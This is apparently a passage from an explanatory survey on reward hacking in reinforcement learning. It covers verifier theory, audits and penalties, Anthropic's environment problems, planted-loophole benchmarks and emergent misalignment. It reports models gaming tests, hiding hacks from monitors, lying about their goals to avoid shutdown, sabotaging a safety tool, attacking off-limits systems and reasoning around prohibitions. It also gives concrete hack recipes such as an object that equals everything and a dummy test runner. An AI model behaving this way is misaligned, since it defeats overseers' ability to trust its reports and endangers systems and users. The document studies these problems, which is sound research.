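Correctness falls when the loss from hacks taking up more of the accepted answers is larger than the gain from the verifier accepting more answers overall. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 45%, correctness drops from 42% to 38.5%.

A correct answer and a hack earn the same reward here, so it isn't obvious why training should favour the hack. Moya and colleagues derive the growth rate of the ratio of hacks to correct answers:

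d/dt log(hacks / correct) = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|²]

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers fastest, respectively. The term with q, called hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so common hacks get more reinforcement. The other term, leakage, arises because the same parameters produce every kind of answer. A change that favors correct answers over rejected ones may also favor hacks over correct answers. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, hacks' share of accepted answers shrinks.

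In the simplest case, there is one answer of each kind, each with its own adjustable number. The growth rate is then (1 − p) × (the hack's probability − the correct answer's probability), so the more common of the two accepted answers pulls further ahead. A hack can therefore win just by starting out more common, even if it earns no more reward than the correct answer.

In the simulations, correctness also depended on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. At 10%, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Reward went up in all three cases.

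### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of answers, rewards and parameter updates can't guarantee that a developer will find the hacks. Two tasks can have the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in one task and some accepted answers wrong in the other. Training depends on the verifier's rewards, which are the same in both, so the two records are statistically identical. An alarm based only on the record goes off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

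Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks doesn't show which ones. The verifier gives correct answers and hacks the same rewards, so the record would not change if the two swapped places. No adjustment based on the record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct answers. This includes regularisation (penalties that limit changes to the model), because it uses only the policy and the verifier's rewards.

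These results rule out only a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of a correct answer, so monitors may still work in practice. Someone who knows what a program is for can read it and notice that it just prints the expected outputs instead of computing them. That knowledge comes from outside the verifier and is the kind of extra information a developer needs, according to the proofs.

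### Seven faulty verifiers and one exact one

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had to use a learned model as their gold standard, and that model could be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task where a program can compute the true reward of every answer.

The model's task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a program that allows or blocks the actions of an AI agent. The gate applies an ordered list of rules to ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. The features combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to work out the decision for each one. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences giving the reasons.

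A good explanation includes only the features that determine the decision. Suppose a gate blocks emails from interns to public websites. Once the tool (email), the role (intern) and the destination (public website) are fixed, the other seven features can't change the decision. If all three are needed to guarantee that decision, they form a minimal sufficient reason. A program called an oracle finds every such set by checking all 1,024 subsets of the ten features.

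The exact reward combines two measures. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of such a reason that the explanation covers, taking the reason it covers best. The reward is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

minus deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. If an explanation cites eight features and only three matter, its precision is 3/8. If those three form a complete reason, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.55.

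Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on sample explanations until it scored 0.731 on gates it had not trained on. They then trained it for 150 steps with reinforcement learning, using either the exact reward or one of seven faulty versions. The exact verifier scored every answer in each run, but only the chosen version affected training. For each verifier, the table shows how often it preferred the worse of two prepared test answers (a tie counts as half an error) and the true reward at the end of training. Where two numbers appear, they come from two runs.

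| Verifier | Fault | Preferred the worse answer | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 19% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 45% | 0.714 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature as cited or uncited 15% of the time | 19% | 0.678, 0.648 |
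| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 4% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Uses a rule list with one rule missing | 7% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to pick out the cited features | 9% | 0.865 |

The model hacked the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. Neither verifier penalizes irrelevant features, so citing nearly everything is a safe way to score well. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and got full marks from the sufficiency verifier but 0.55 from the exact one. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the change.

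By the end of the first sufficiency run, the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, but that verifier's score on new gates was 0.940. The two sufficiency runs finished 0.204 and 0.232 below the average of the runs trained on the exact reward. The recall-only run finished 0.179 below that average, with a reported score of 0.974.

Outcome-only training failed differently. The prompt already contained the decision, so almost every explanation stated it correctly and earned full marks. Every advantage was therefore zero in 137 of the 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps about the reasons for the decision, even though the reward was accurate about the decision itself. Its true reward ended at 0.714, close to where it started and 0.158 below the exact-reward average.

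Random noise did about as much damage as hacking in these runs. When the researchers raised the misreading rate to 30%, the true reward ended at 0.641. But the noisy verifier's score ended lower, at 0.456 in training, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. Hacking is harder to notice because the reported score goes up.

How a verifier ranked answers mattered more than the exact scores it gave them. The verifier with outdated rules scored answers more than 0.3 too low by the end, yet the model trained on it did as well as one trained on the exact reward. This is because training compares answers within a group, and the verifier still ranked them mostly correctly. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too generously did an estimated 2.3 times as much damage as ones that scored too harshly, though the 95% interval is wide (1.7 to 7.3).

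The size of the damage also varied a lot between setups. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten more runs with different software, settings and, in some cases, a different model. All ten showed damage, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for the gap, and none held up. The model's starting ability did make a difference, perhaps because finding the hack takes some skill. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage at first, but 0.087 after longer preliminary training on sample explanations.

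The good result for the language-model judge comes from a single run on a narrow task. The judge only had to list the features an explanation mentioned, and a program did the rest of the scoring. Judging whether a research proposal is good is much harder.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a verifier before training against it, to see how often it prefers the worse answer. The test takes little compute and doesn't require training a model. Outside a toy task, though, there is no oracle to identify the worse answer, so people would have to judge at least the answers used in the test.

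### Correcting the verifier with audits

During training, people can also check a sample of the answers that the verifier passes. Moya and colleagues use these audits to correct the verifier's reward. Simply lowering the probability of every hack the audits find can also lower the probability of correct answers, because all answers share the same parameters. In one of their simulations, both probabilities fell at first.

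Their solution is to remove the part of the push that would change how fast acceptance is rising:

change in parameters = g − λP∇(probability of audited hacks)

The vector g is the direction that raises the verifier's reward fastest, ∇ is the gradient of the probability written after it, P removes any component along g, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because P removes that component, the correction doesn't immediately change how fast acceptance rises. Every accepted answer is either a hack or correct, so any probability the correction removes from hacks goes to correct answers. The formal guarantee holds only if the audits cover every hack the model might produce and the correction is stronger than the pressure towards hacking.

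The correction was tested on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint was a hack that produced a wrong answer the verifier would accept. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on examples that were 30% correct, 30% hacks and 40% answers the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

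Auditing a quarter worked almost as well as auditing everything, but the conditions were favourable. The model had one obvious hack, which the researchers had taught it, and the audit labels were always right. Auditing a sample would be less useful against a rare hack, or one that human auditors don't recognise.

Audits can also work through the reward itself. In the earlier example, suppose people audit a share a of passing answers, and a hack they catch scores −c instead of 1. The average reward for a hack is then

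0.9 × [(1 − a) − ac] = 0.9 × [1 − a(1 + c)]

An honest attempt still averages 0.3. Hacking stops paying when a exceeds (2/3)/(1 + c).

| Score for a caught hack | Share of passing answers to audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| −1 | 33% |
| −5 | 11% |

Taking away the reward for a caught hack requires people to audit many answers, while a penalty of 5 lets them skip almost nine in ten. This assumes that audits never miss a hack or mistake an honest answer for one.

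Real reviewers miss many errors, and EduPanel's experts caught only 44% of the ones planted. If auditors catch hacks at the same rate, the required audit share at c = 5 rises from 11% to 25%. At c = 0, even auditing everything isn't enough, because a hack still earns 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.50 on average, compared with 0.30 for an honest attempt.

The training algorithm can also cancel much of a large penalty. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, points out that one very low score increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so beyond a certain point a bigger penalty barely changes the update. Suppose a group of eight contains one hack and seven honest attempts, two of which pass. If auditors catch the hack, its advantage can't go below −2.65, however large the penalty c is. To make the hack's average advantage negative, people would have to audit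 about 32% of passing answers at c = 5, and at least 31% at any larger penalty.

In an experiment that supports this, *TAP* multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8. Most attempts in the risky setting still ended in a violation. The agent rarely learned to check before acting.

### When penalties teach concealment

So far we have assumed that the chance of catching a hack is fixed, but a model can also learn to hide its hacks. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that receives a reward for completing its task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average after penalties, training favours breaking it. The agent may learn to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should take them as evidence of what its designers want.

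Baum argues that the same incentive can favour motivated reasoning, such as talking oneself into the view that a rule doesn't apply. This can happen even if the reward never depends directly on the reasoning, because rewarding a violation also strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before it. Separate training in good behaviour may not help, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules only during that training. More training can also make an agent better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. A better monitor helps, but in Baum's view it leaves developers in a contest in which even one loss might be unacceptable.

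Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, explains when a model benefits from concealing its cheating. Suppose undetected cheating earns a reward of 1 and detected cheating earns 0. If the monitor detects 80% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, open cheating earns 0.2 on average, and concealed cheating earns 0.8 minus any reward lost by hiding it. Concealment is the better choice if that loss is less than 0.6. A monitor that catches mostly open cheating can therefore make concealment more attractive, and the fall in detected cases may look like success.

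Economists have studied the same problem in law enforcement, where a large enough fine can make up for rare inspections. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) apply that reasoning to AI agents. They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. The evidence has to survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not be able to learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from cheating, no penalty or amount of auditing will deter every agent.

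The condition on penalties may be harder to meet than it looks. Gans and Holden reason that developers can set penalties as high as they like because they write the training objective. But Gans and Holden add that a penalty in the objective doesn't necessarily change what an agent prefers. GRPO's rescaling, for example, can leave a large penalty with only a small effect.

They use their model to explain an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, obtained by unauthorised means. They expected OpenAI to check how they had got the answers, and they kept attacking systems partly to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would only lose them the credit for the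 task. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks they discussed, so honest work was likely to earn no credit. These conditions correspond to lowering the honest pass rate in the worked example from 30% to 0 and setting c = 0. Hacking then has a higher expected reward than honest work unless people audit every passing answer and never miss a hack.

One remedy is to reward the model for stopping and reporting honestly instead of cheating. Hochberg finds that this reward has to match what concealed cheating would earn, which comes close to the full reward for the task when concealment is easy and hard to detect. Without penalties, such a reward doesn't prevent cheating on tasks the model could solve honestly. Changing the check so that the cheat no longer passes is more effective, because cheating then earns nothing even when nobody notices it, and hiding it has no benefit. But developers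 have to find the loophole first.

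## Coding environments at Anthropic: tests, loopholes and human review

Developers usually score a model's code by running tests on it. A unit test calls one part of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Programmers wrote such tests long before anyone trained AI on them, and a computer can run hundreds in seconds. But a test checks only the input it uses, and a model that can run commands may be able to access the tests.

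### What a coding environment contains

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) describes the layout of Terminal Bench, a widely used set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each task has the usual parts: a written instruction, a recipe for building a sandbox, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows the task is solvable. The sandbox is an isolated computer system where the agent can run commands without affecting anything outside it. If the task is to repair existing software, the sandbox also contains a repository, the folder that holds the project's files.

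In training, the environment's software builds a fresh sandbox and gives the model the instruction. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops or runs out of time. The software then runs the tests and turns the result into a reward, typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. For a bug fix, some tests fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. Others passed before and should still pass, so the model gets no reward if its fix breaks something else.

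### Passing the tests without doing the job

Suppose the repository holds a calendar program, and the instruction is to fix a function called `is_leap`, which gives wrong answers for some years. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a century year must divide by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. The environment's author writes four tests, for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The model could pass them all with a function that contains one line:

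`return year in (2000, 2024)`

This gets 2028 wrong, along with almost every other leap year. The author adds tests for 1996, 2028 and 2100, and now the model writes:

`return year % 4 == 0 and year not in (1900, 2100)`

The new version passes all seven tests and is right for every year from 1801 to 2199, but it treats 1700 as a leap year. That is probably good enough for a hotel booking calendar but is a bug in one for a history archive, and the tests don't indicate which use is intended.

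More tests would help. Between the years 1 and 9999, the second version is wrong for 73 years, or 0.73% of them. It has a 48% chance of passing tests on 100 years picked at random, but only a 0.07% chance with 1,000. The author could test all 9,999 years, but most programs accept far too many inputs for that. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to check them all.

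Some tricks work against any number of tests. In Python, a programmer can define a new kind of object and decide what counts as equal to it. If `is_leap` returns an object that equals everything, the test `is_leap(1900) == False` passes, and so does every other test in that form. The test's author can block this by requiring the result to be exactly `True` or `False`. But the stricter test also rejects some legitimate programs that return 1 and 0, which the old test accepted because Python treats those numbers as equal to `True` and `False`.

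Loopholes are common in real environments too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, in which researchers told three leading models to look for hacks without showing them the verifier's code. Of these tasks, 409 (22%) had at least one hack. In Terminal Bench 2.0, 47 of 89 did. A language model identified the hacks, and people audited its work. The models often found several exploits for the same task, so blocking one could leave others open. To address this, the researchers have an AI model repeatedly search for exploits and repair the verifier, then confirm that honest solutions still pass.

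A test can also check for behavior the instruction never mentioned. If a test requires `is_leap` to report an error for the year 0, a model that does exactly what the instruction asks will fail, while one that reads the tests will pass. The environment then rewards only attempts in which the model read the tests or guessed the missing requirement.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described problems with its reinforcement learning environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The document followed security incidents that summer in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. Its discussion of the environments is general, including those for coding.

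Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, tended to hack rewards, and Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training. The company then started building tools to monitor for bad behavior during reinforcement learning. It began with a few classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, and eventually had an automated review of every environment before and during training.

In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote these notes in environments that didn't. It also kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Presumably the scoring gave credit for caveats whether or not the answer needed them. Anthropic went back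 to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments, and resumed training.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each one the review system flagged, and staff could not filter or fix hacks and faulty configurations as quickly as they appeared.

The company also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. If the code that computes the reward can read that reasoning, it may score an attempt lower when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, and the model may then learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview reported that this affected about 8% of training episodes, all in tasks involving a computer's graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems.

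In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the software that runs them, so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process, and every repaired environment had to be recertified before returning to training.

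During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and each flagged environment stayed out of the mix until someone fixed it.

Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. After the summer's security incidents, it paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for a manual review.

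### Certifying environments instead of labelling outputs

Tests supplied the reward, and people at Anthropic decided whether each environment was fit to train on. Reviewing environments takes far fewer judgements than labelling outputs, but if a reviewer wrongly approves one, it can reward the same hack on every attempt until someone notices. The reviewer also has to guess which hacks a model might find as it improves.

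Human review can become the bottleneck. Suppose a company builds 1,000 environments, of which 100 are faulty, and its monitor flags 90 of the faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers then have 180 flags to check, half of them false alarms. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real ones, 18 faulty environments enter training because of their mistakes, and 10 because the monitor missed them. If the company doubles its output, the same reviewers have 360 flags to check and are likely to spend less time on each. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would probably miss more faulty environments.

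Anthropic's April risk update gives some evidence of how well the automatic checks work. The company had not measured how well its check before training worked, although it had found numerous faults. Anthropic had tested its monitor for use during training on a set of realistic reward hacks. For about 90% of them, the monitor caught the hack often enough that Anthropic would have rated it a severe issue.

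Several of the hacks the monitor missed look a lot like ordinary work. In one type, the model completes only the part of the task that will be graded, and in another, it looks for tasks that offer easy points. The monitor also had trouble with a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. To spot the first type, a monitor has to know the task's purpose as well as what the tests cover. That purpose was also missing from the `is_leap` tests.

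Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of hacks that the monitor reliably caught, so that the monitor would be less likely to notice them. After one rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and learn from the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers this second setup an unrealistically hard test of the monitor because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

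Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 hackable environments. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), they write that reward hacking is very hard to remove from large-scale reinforcement learning and will probably become harder to remove as models improve. More environments and more capable models both add to the reviewers' work, and hiring more reviewers helps only if they can recognise the hacks.

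### What rests on Anthropic's word

Outsiders can't check most of this account. Anthropic gives the figure of more than 10% without the total number of environments, and doesn't separate those that rewarded cheating from those that simply didn't work. It also doesn't say how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed. These admissions are embarrassing, so the company had little reason to invent them, but they could still understate the problem.

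Anthropic's claims about the benefits of its work deserve more caution. The company suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and it calls the spring's work a major reason why its released models are unlikely to show more dangerous reward seeking. The experiment with 80 hackable environments supports the claim that bad environments do harm, but it doesn't show how much the freeze helped, because nobody compared the same model trained with and without the freeze.

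The figures for leaked reasoning have changed since April. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which puts the share for Mythos Preview at 5.1%, compared with about 8% in April. The two figures may count different things, since the later one covers only leaked episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. The August report also gives 2.7% for the later Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic admits there that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more.

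In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research counts the Mythos Preview leak as at least the second independent failure of its kind. It also warns that human oversight will be spread thinner as AI systems do more of the development work. Redwood's criticism still relies on Anthropic's own April figure.

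According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the Risk Report but had not done so. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, with wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks. The investigation is about the security incidents, so it may not establish how many environments were faulty or how well the company repaired them.

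### Measuring hacking with planted loopholes

People or language models usually look for hacks by reading what an agent did, and both make mistakes. Roth and colleagues avoid this by planting the loophole themselves. They added an `admin/` folder to the sandbox of each of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1, a version in which the benchmark's maintainers had revised 28 tasks after community review. The folder contains the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. A program records every attempt to read or change these files. A script sets this up automatically, so the method works on any task in the same format.

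The researchers ran five AI agents on every task under five conditions. In one condition, the agent received the ordinary instruction. The other four added a warning, ranging from a vague remark that the environment might contain a loophole to an explicit order not to read `admin/`. The 2,225 runs cost about $2,500. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

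| Agent's model | No warning | "There may be a loophole; avoid it" | "There may be an information leak; don't exploit it" | "Don't access solution or test files" | "Don't read `admin/`" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
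| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

(The warnings are paraphrased.)

A vague warning roughly halved the rate at which four of the five models opened the files, and a specific warning brought it close to zero. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the realistic case, because a designer who knew about a loophole could simply remove it. With the vague warning, these four models still opened the files in 12% to 25% of runs. The fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened them more often with the vague warning than with none, and it still opened them in about one run in six when the prompt forbade it.

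The agents' reasoning shows how a prohibition can fail. After being told not to read the contents of `admin/`, GLM-5.2 noted that it had already run the solution script, and reasoned that the instruction banned reading but not running. Claude Opus 5 had been warned about a possible information leak. While trying to crack a password, it opened the reference solution to find the method, which it argued was different from the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether using the solution script counted as an exploit and concluded that it was valid problem-solving.

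Hacking was more common on harder tasks. Under the vague warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, so it is likely that many agents found the folder while initially looking around. Rates like these would matter in training, since hacking in the earlier worked example started at just 1% and became the dominant behavior.

Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the benchmark misses agents that cheat without touching the planted files. But the rates may also be too high. The researchers say a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. So when the prompt contained no warning, an agent that opened the folder broke no explicit rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the full reference solution in the test file and offered to redo the task without it. The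 benchmark counts this as a hack whether or not the agent discloses it.

Hacking rates are very different on other benchmarks. When Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instruction and a model can pass only by cheating, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which offers shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. A low hacking rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when it meets a different loophole.

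Developers could also plant files like these in training environments and use a program to flag each access automatically. This would reduce the reviewers' work, but only for loopholes someone had thought to plant.

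## What models learn when cheating is rewarded

A model rewarded for one attempt at one task can learn something broader from it. Suppose a coding model earns full marks by hard-coding the expected test results. It may learn only that trick, but it may also learn to look for weak tests, or to work out what output will score well and produce it. These lessons lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the model learned to cheat, but to different behaviour on new tasks. Several groups have therefore deliberately rewarded models for cheating and then tested them in other environments.

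Reward hacking refers to what a model does, and reward seeking to the reasoning behind it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each way the two can combine.

| | Reward seeking | No reward seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A model concludes that hard-coding the test results will earn more reward, and does it | The CoastRunners boat circles in its lagoon with no concept of a reward |
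| No reward hacking | A model considers hard-coding the results but expects a grader to notice, so it solves the task properly | A model solves the task as intended and never thinks about the score |

The hardest model to spot is one that solves the task properly because it expects a grader to notice cheating. Its work is fine, so ordinary tests find no problem, but Meinke expects such a model to misbehave once it predicts that graders are absent, flawed or easy to fool.

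A model can also hack purely out of habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about the reward. Developers could probably train that habit away by fixing the tests that reward it, but a reward-seeking model would adapt to the new tests and still be seeking reward.

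### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model it had rewarded for cheating on coding tasks also began to lie and sabotage its users' work. The paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, builds on earlier research into emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the earlier experiments, models trained to imitate examples of insecure code also gave malicious advice and argued that humans should be enslaved.

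Anthropic's team started with a model trained to predict text and gave it descriptions of ways to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describes the two ways of doing this. In one version, the model trained on synthetic documents (invented articles, papers and blog posts) that described the hacks. In the other, the prompt for each task described them. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding environments from its real training runs, choosing environments in which the hacks worked. One hack used an object that equals everything, like the one that passed the `is_leap` tests. Another ended the program before any test could fail, and a third changed the test report to "passed".

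The model learned to cheat, as expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to follow safety rules. Nobody had trained or told it to deceive anyone, but when asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it said that it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

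Golechha and colleagues note that in Anthropic's experiment, training on the synthetic documents alone did not make the model score worse on tests of misalignment. Its scores worsened during reinforcement learning. The documents may still have influenced what the model learned at that stage, since they had taught it about cheating before it cheated.

Anthropic then tried to correct the model with RLHF. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when programming, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved. More varied preference training worked better, which suggests that the original labels had mainly corrected the model's behavior in the kinds of situations they covered.

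### Giving the model permission to cheat

Another remedy that worked was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still cheats and earns the reward, but the permission is meant to keep it from also learning to disobey. If the prompt forbade cheating, each rewarded hack would reinforce both cheating and disobedience. The developers leave the permission out when they release the model.

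The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's experiment, prompts that strictly warned against hacking led to far more misalignment, while prompts that encouraged hacking led to much less. Anthropic uses the latter approach in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks that its other checks miss.

Inoculation prompting doesn't fix the reward, so the model still gets full marks for programs that don't work and may fail to learn the task. Models trained this way can also generalise in undesirable ways, according to a result cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

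In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) try to confine what a model learns from cheating to a designated set of parameters, which developers delete after training. A monitor flags attempts that look like hacks, and the updates from those attempts change only these parameters. This avoids penalising detected hacks, which can teach a model to hide them. Deleting the parameters also prevented hacks that the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

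### A model that misbehaves for a grader

Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model they called Hacker-Opus at large scale on 80 hackable environments from Anthropic's production training. The model was in the Opus class, the company's line of large models. It was meant to show what a real training run might produce if Anthropic had not invested in work to prevent hacks, such as that spring's environment freeze.

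After Hacker-Opus learned to hack in training, the researchers placed it in simulated versions of recent security incidents. In one, they told it that it had access to the real internet but that every system outside the exercise was off limits. It attacked outside systems anyway, even after describing them as real in its reasoning. In another, based on the Hugging Face break-in, it stole credentials and tried to fetch the answer key and take over the grader. In a third, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus checked that the target appeared to be real, then attacked it. The checkpoint used to start its training on hacks never carried out an unauthorised attack.

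The model would also tamper with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. Its reasoning placed great importance on getting the grader's approval or a high score.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no clear grader was present or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Ordinary alignment tests gave little warning because many of them offer no high reward for misbehaving.

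Hacker-Opus behaved differently from the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, which lied about its goals and weakened a safety tool even though it was offered no reward for either. That model behaved more like a generally malicious character, while Hacker-Opus behaved like a contestant willing to cheat to win.

The comparison with the earlier checkpoint makes rewarded cheating a plausible cause of the attacks, but the later model also had more reinforcement learning, which might have made it more persistent even without loopholes. The targets were simulated, so the attacks are only indirect evidence of what the model would do to real ones.

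### Models that only learned to cheat

Researchers mentored at Redwood Research got a milder result in 2026. They trained two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. They used no synthetic documents about cheating, so the models had to discover the hacks themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. Some environments had many tests that a model could neither overwrite nor special-case, and the researchers expected that getting past them would take careful reasoning. GPT-OSS instead replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

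Both models then hacked more often in environments they had not trained on, but not in all of them. They tended to try the first exploit they thought of and stop. In one maze task, a model could game the score if it found the file containing the reward function, but the models seldom looked. A model with a strong drive for reward would probably have searched harder. The researchers concluded that their models had learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them.

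Broader misconduct hardly appeared. Both models scored about zero on the six misalignment evaluations from MacDiarmid and colleagues before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. The researchers also tried to provoke misalignment with the reverse of inoculation prompting. They told the models in extreme terms that hacking was unacceptable while continuing to reward it. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered. The models never mentioned the warning in the records the researchers read, and their misalignment scores did not change. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that strict warnings made misalignment worse, unless the prompt had stopped affecting the models.

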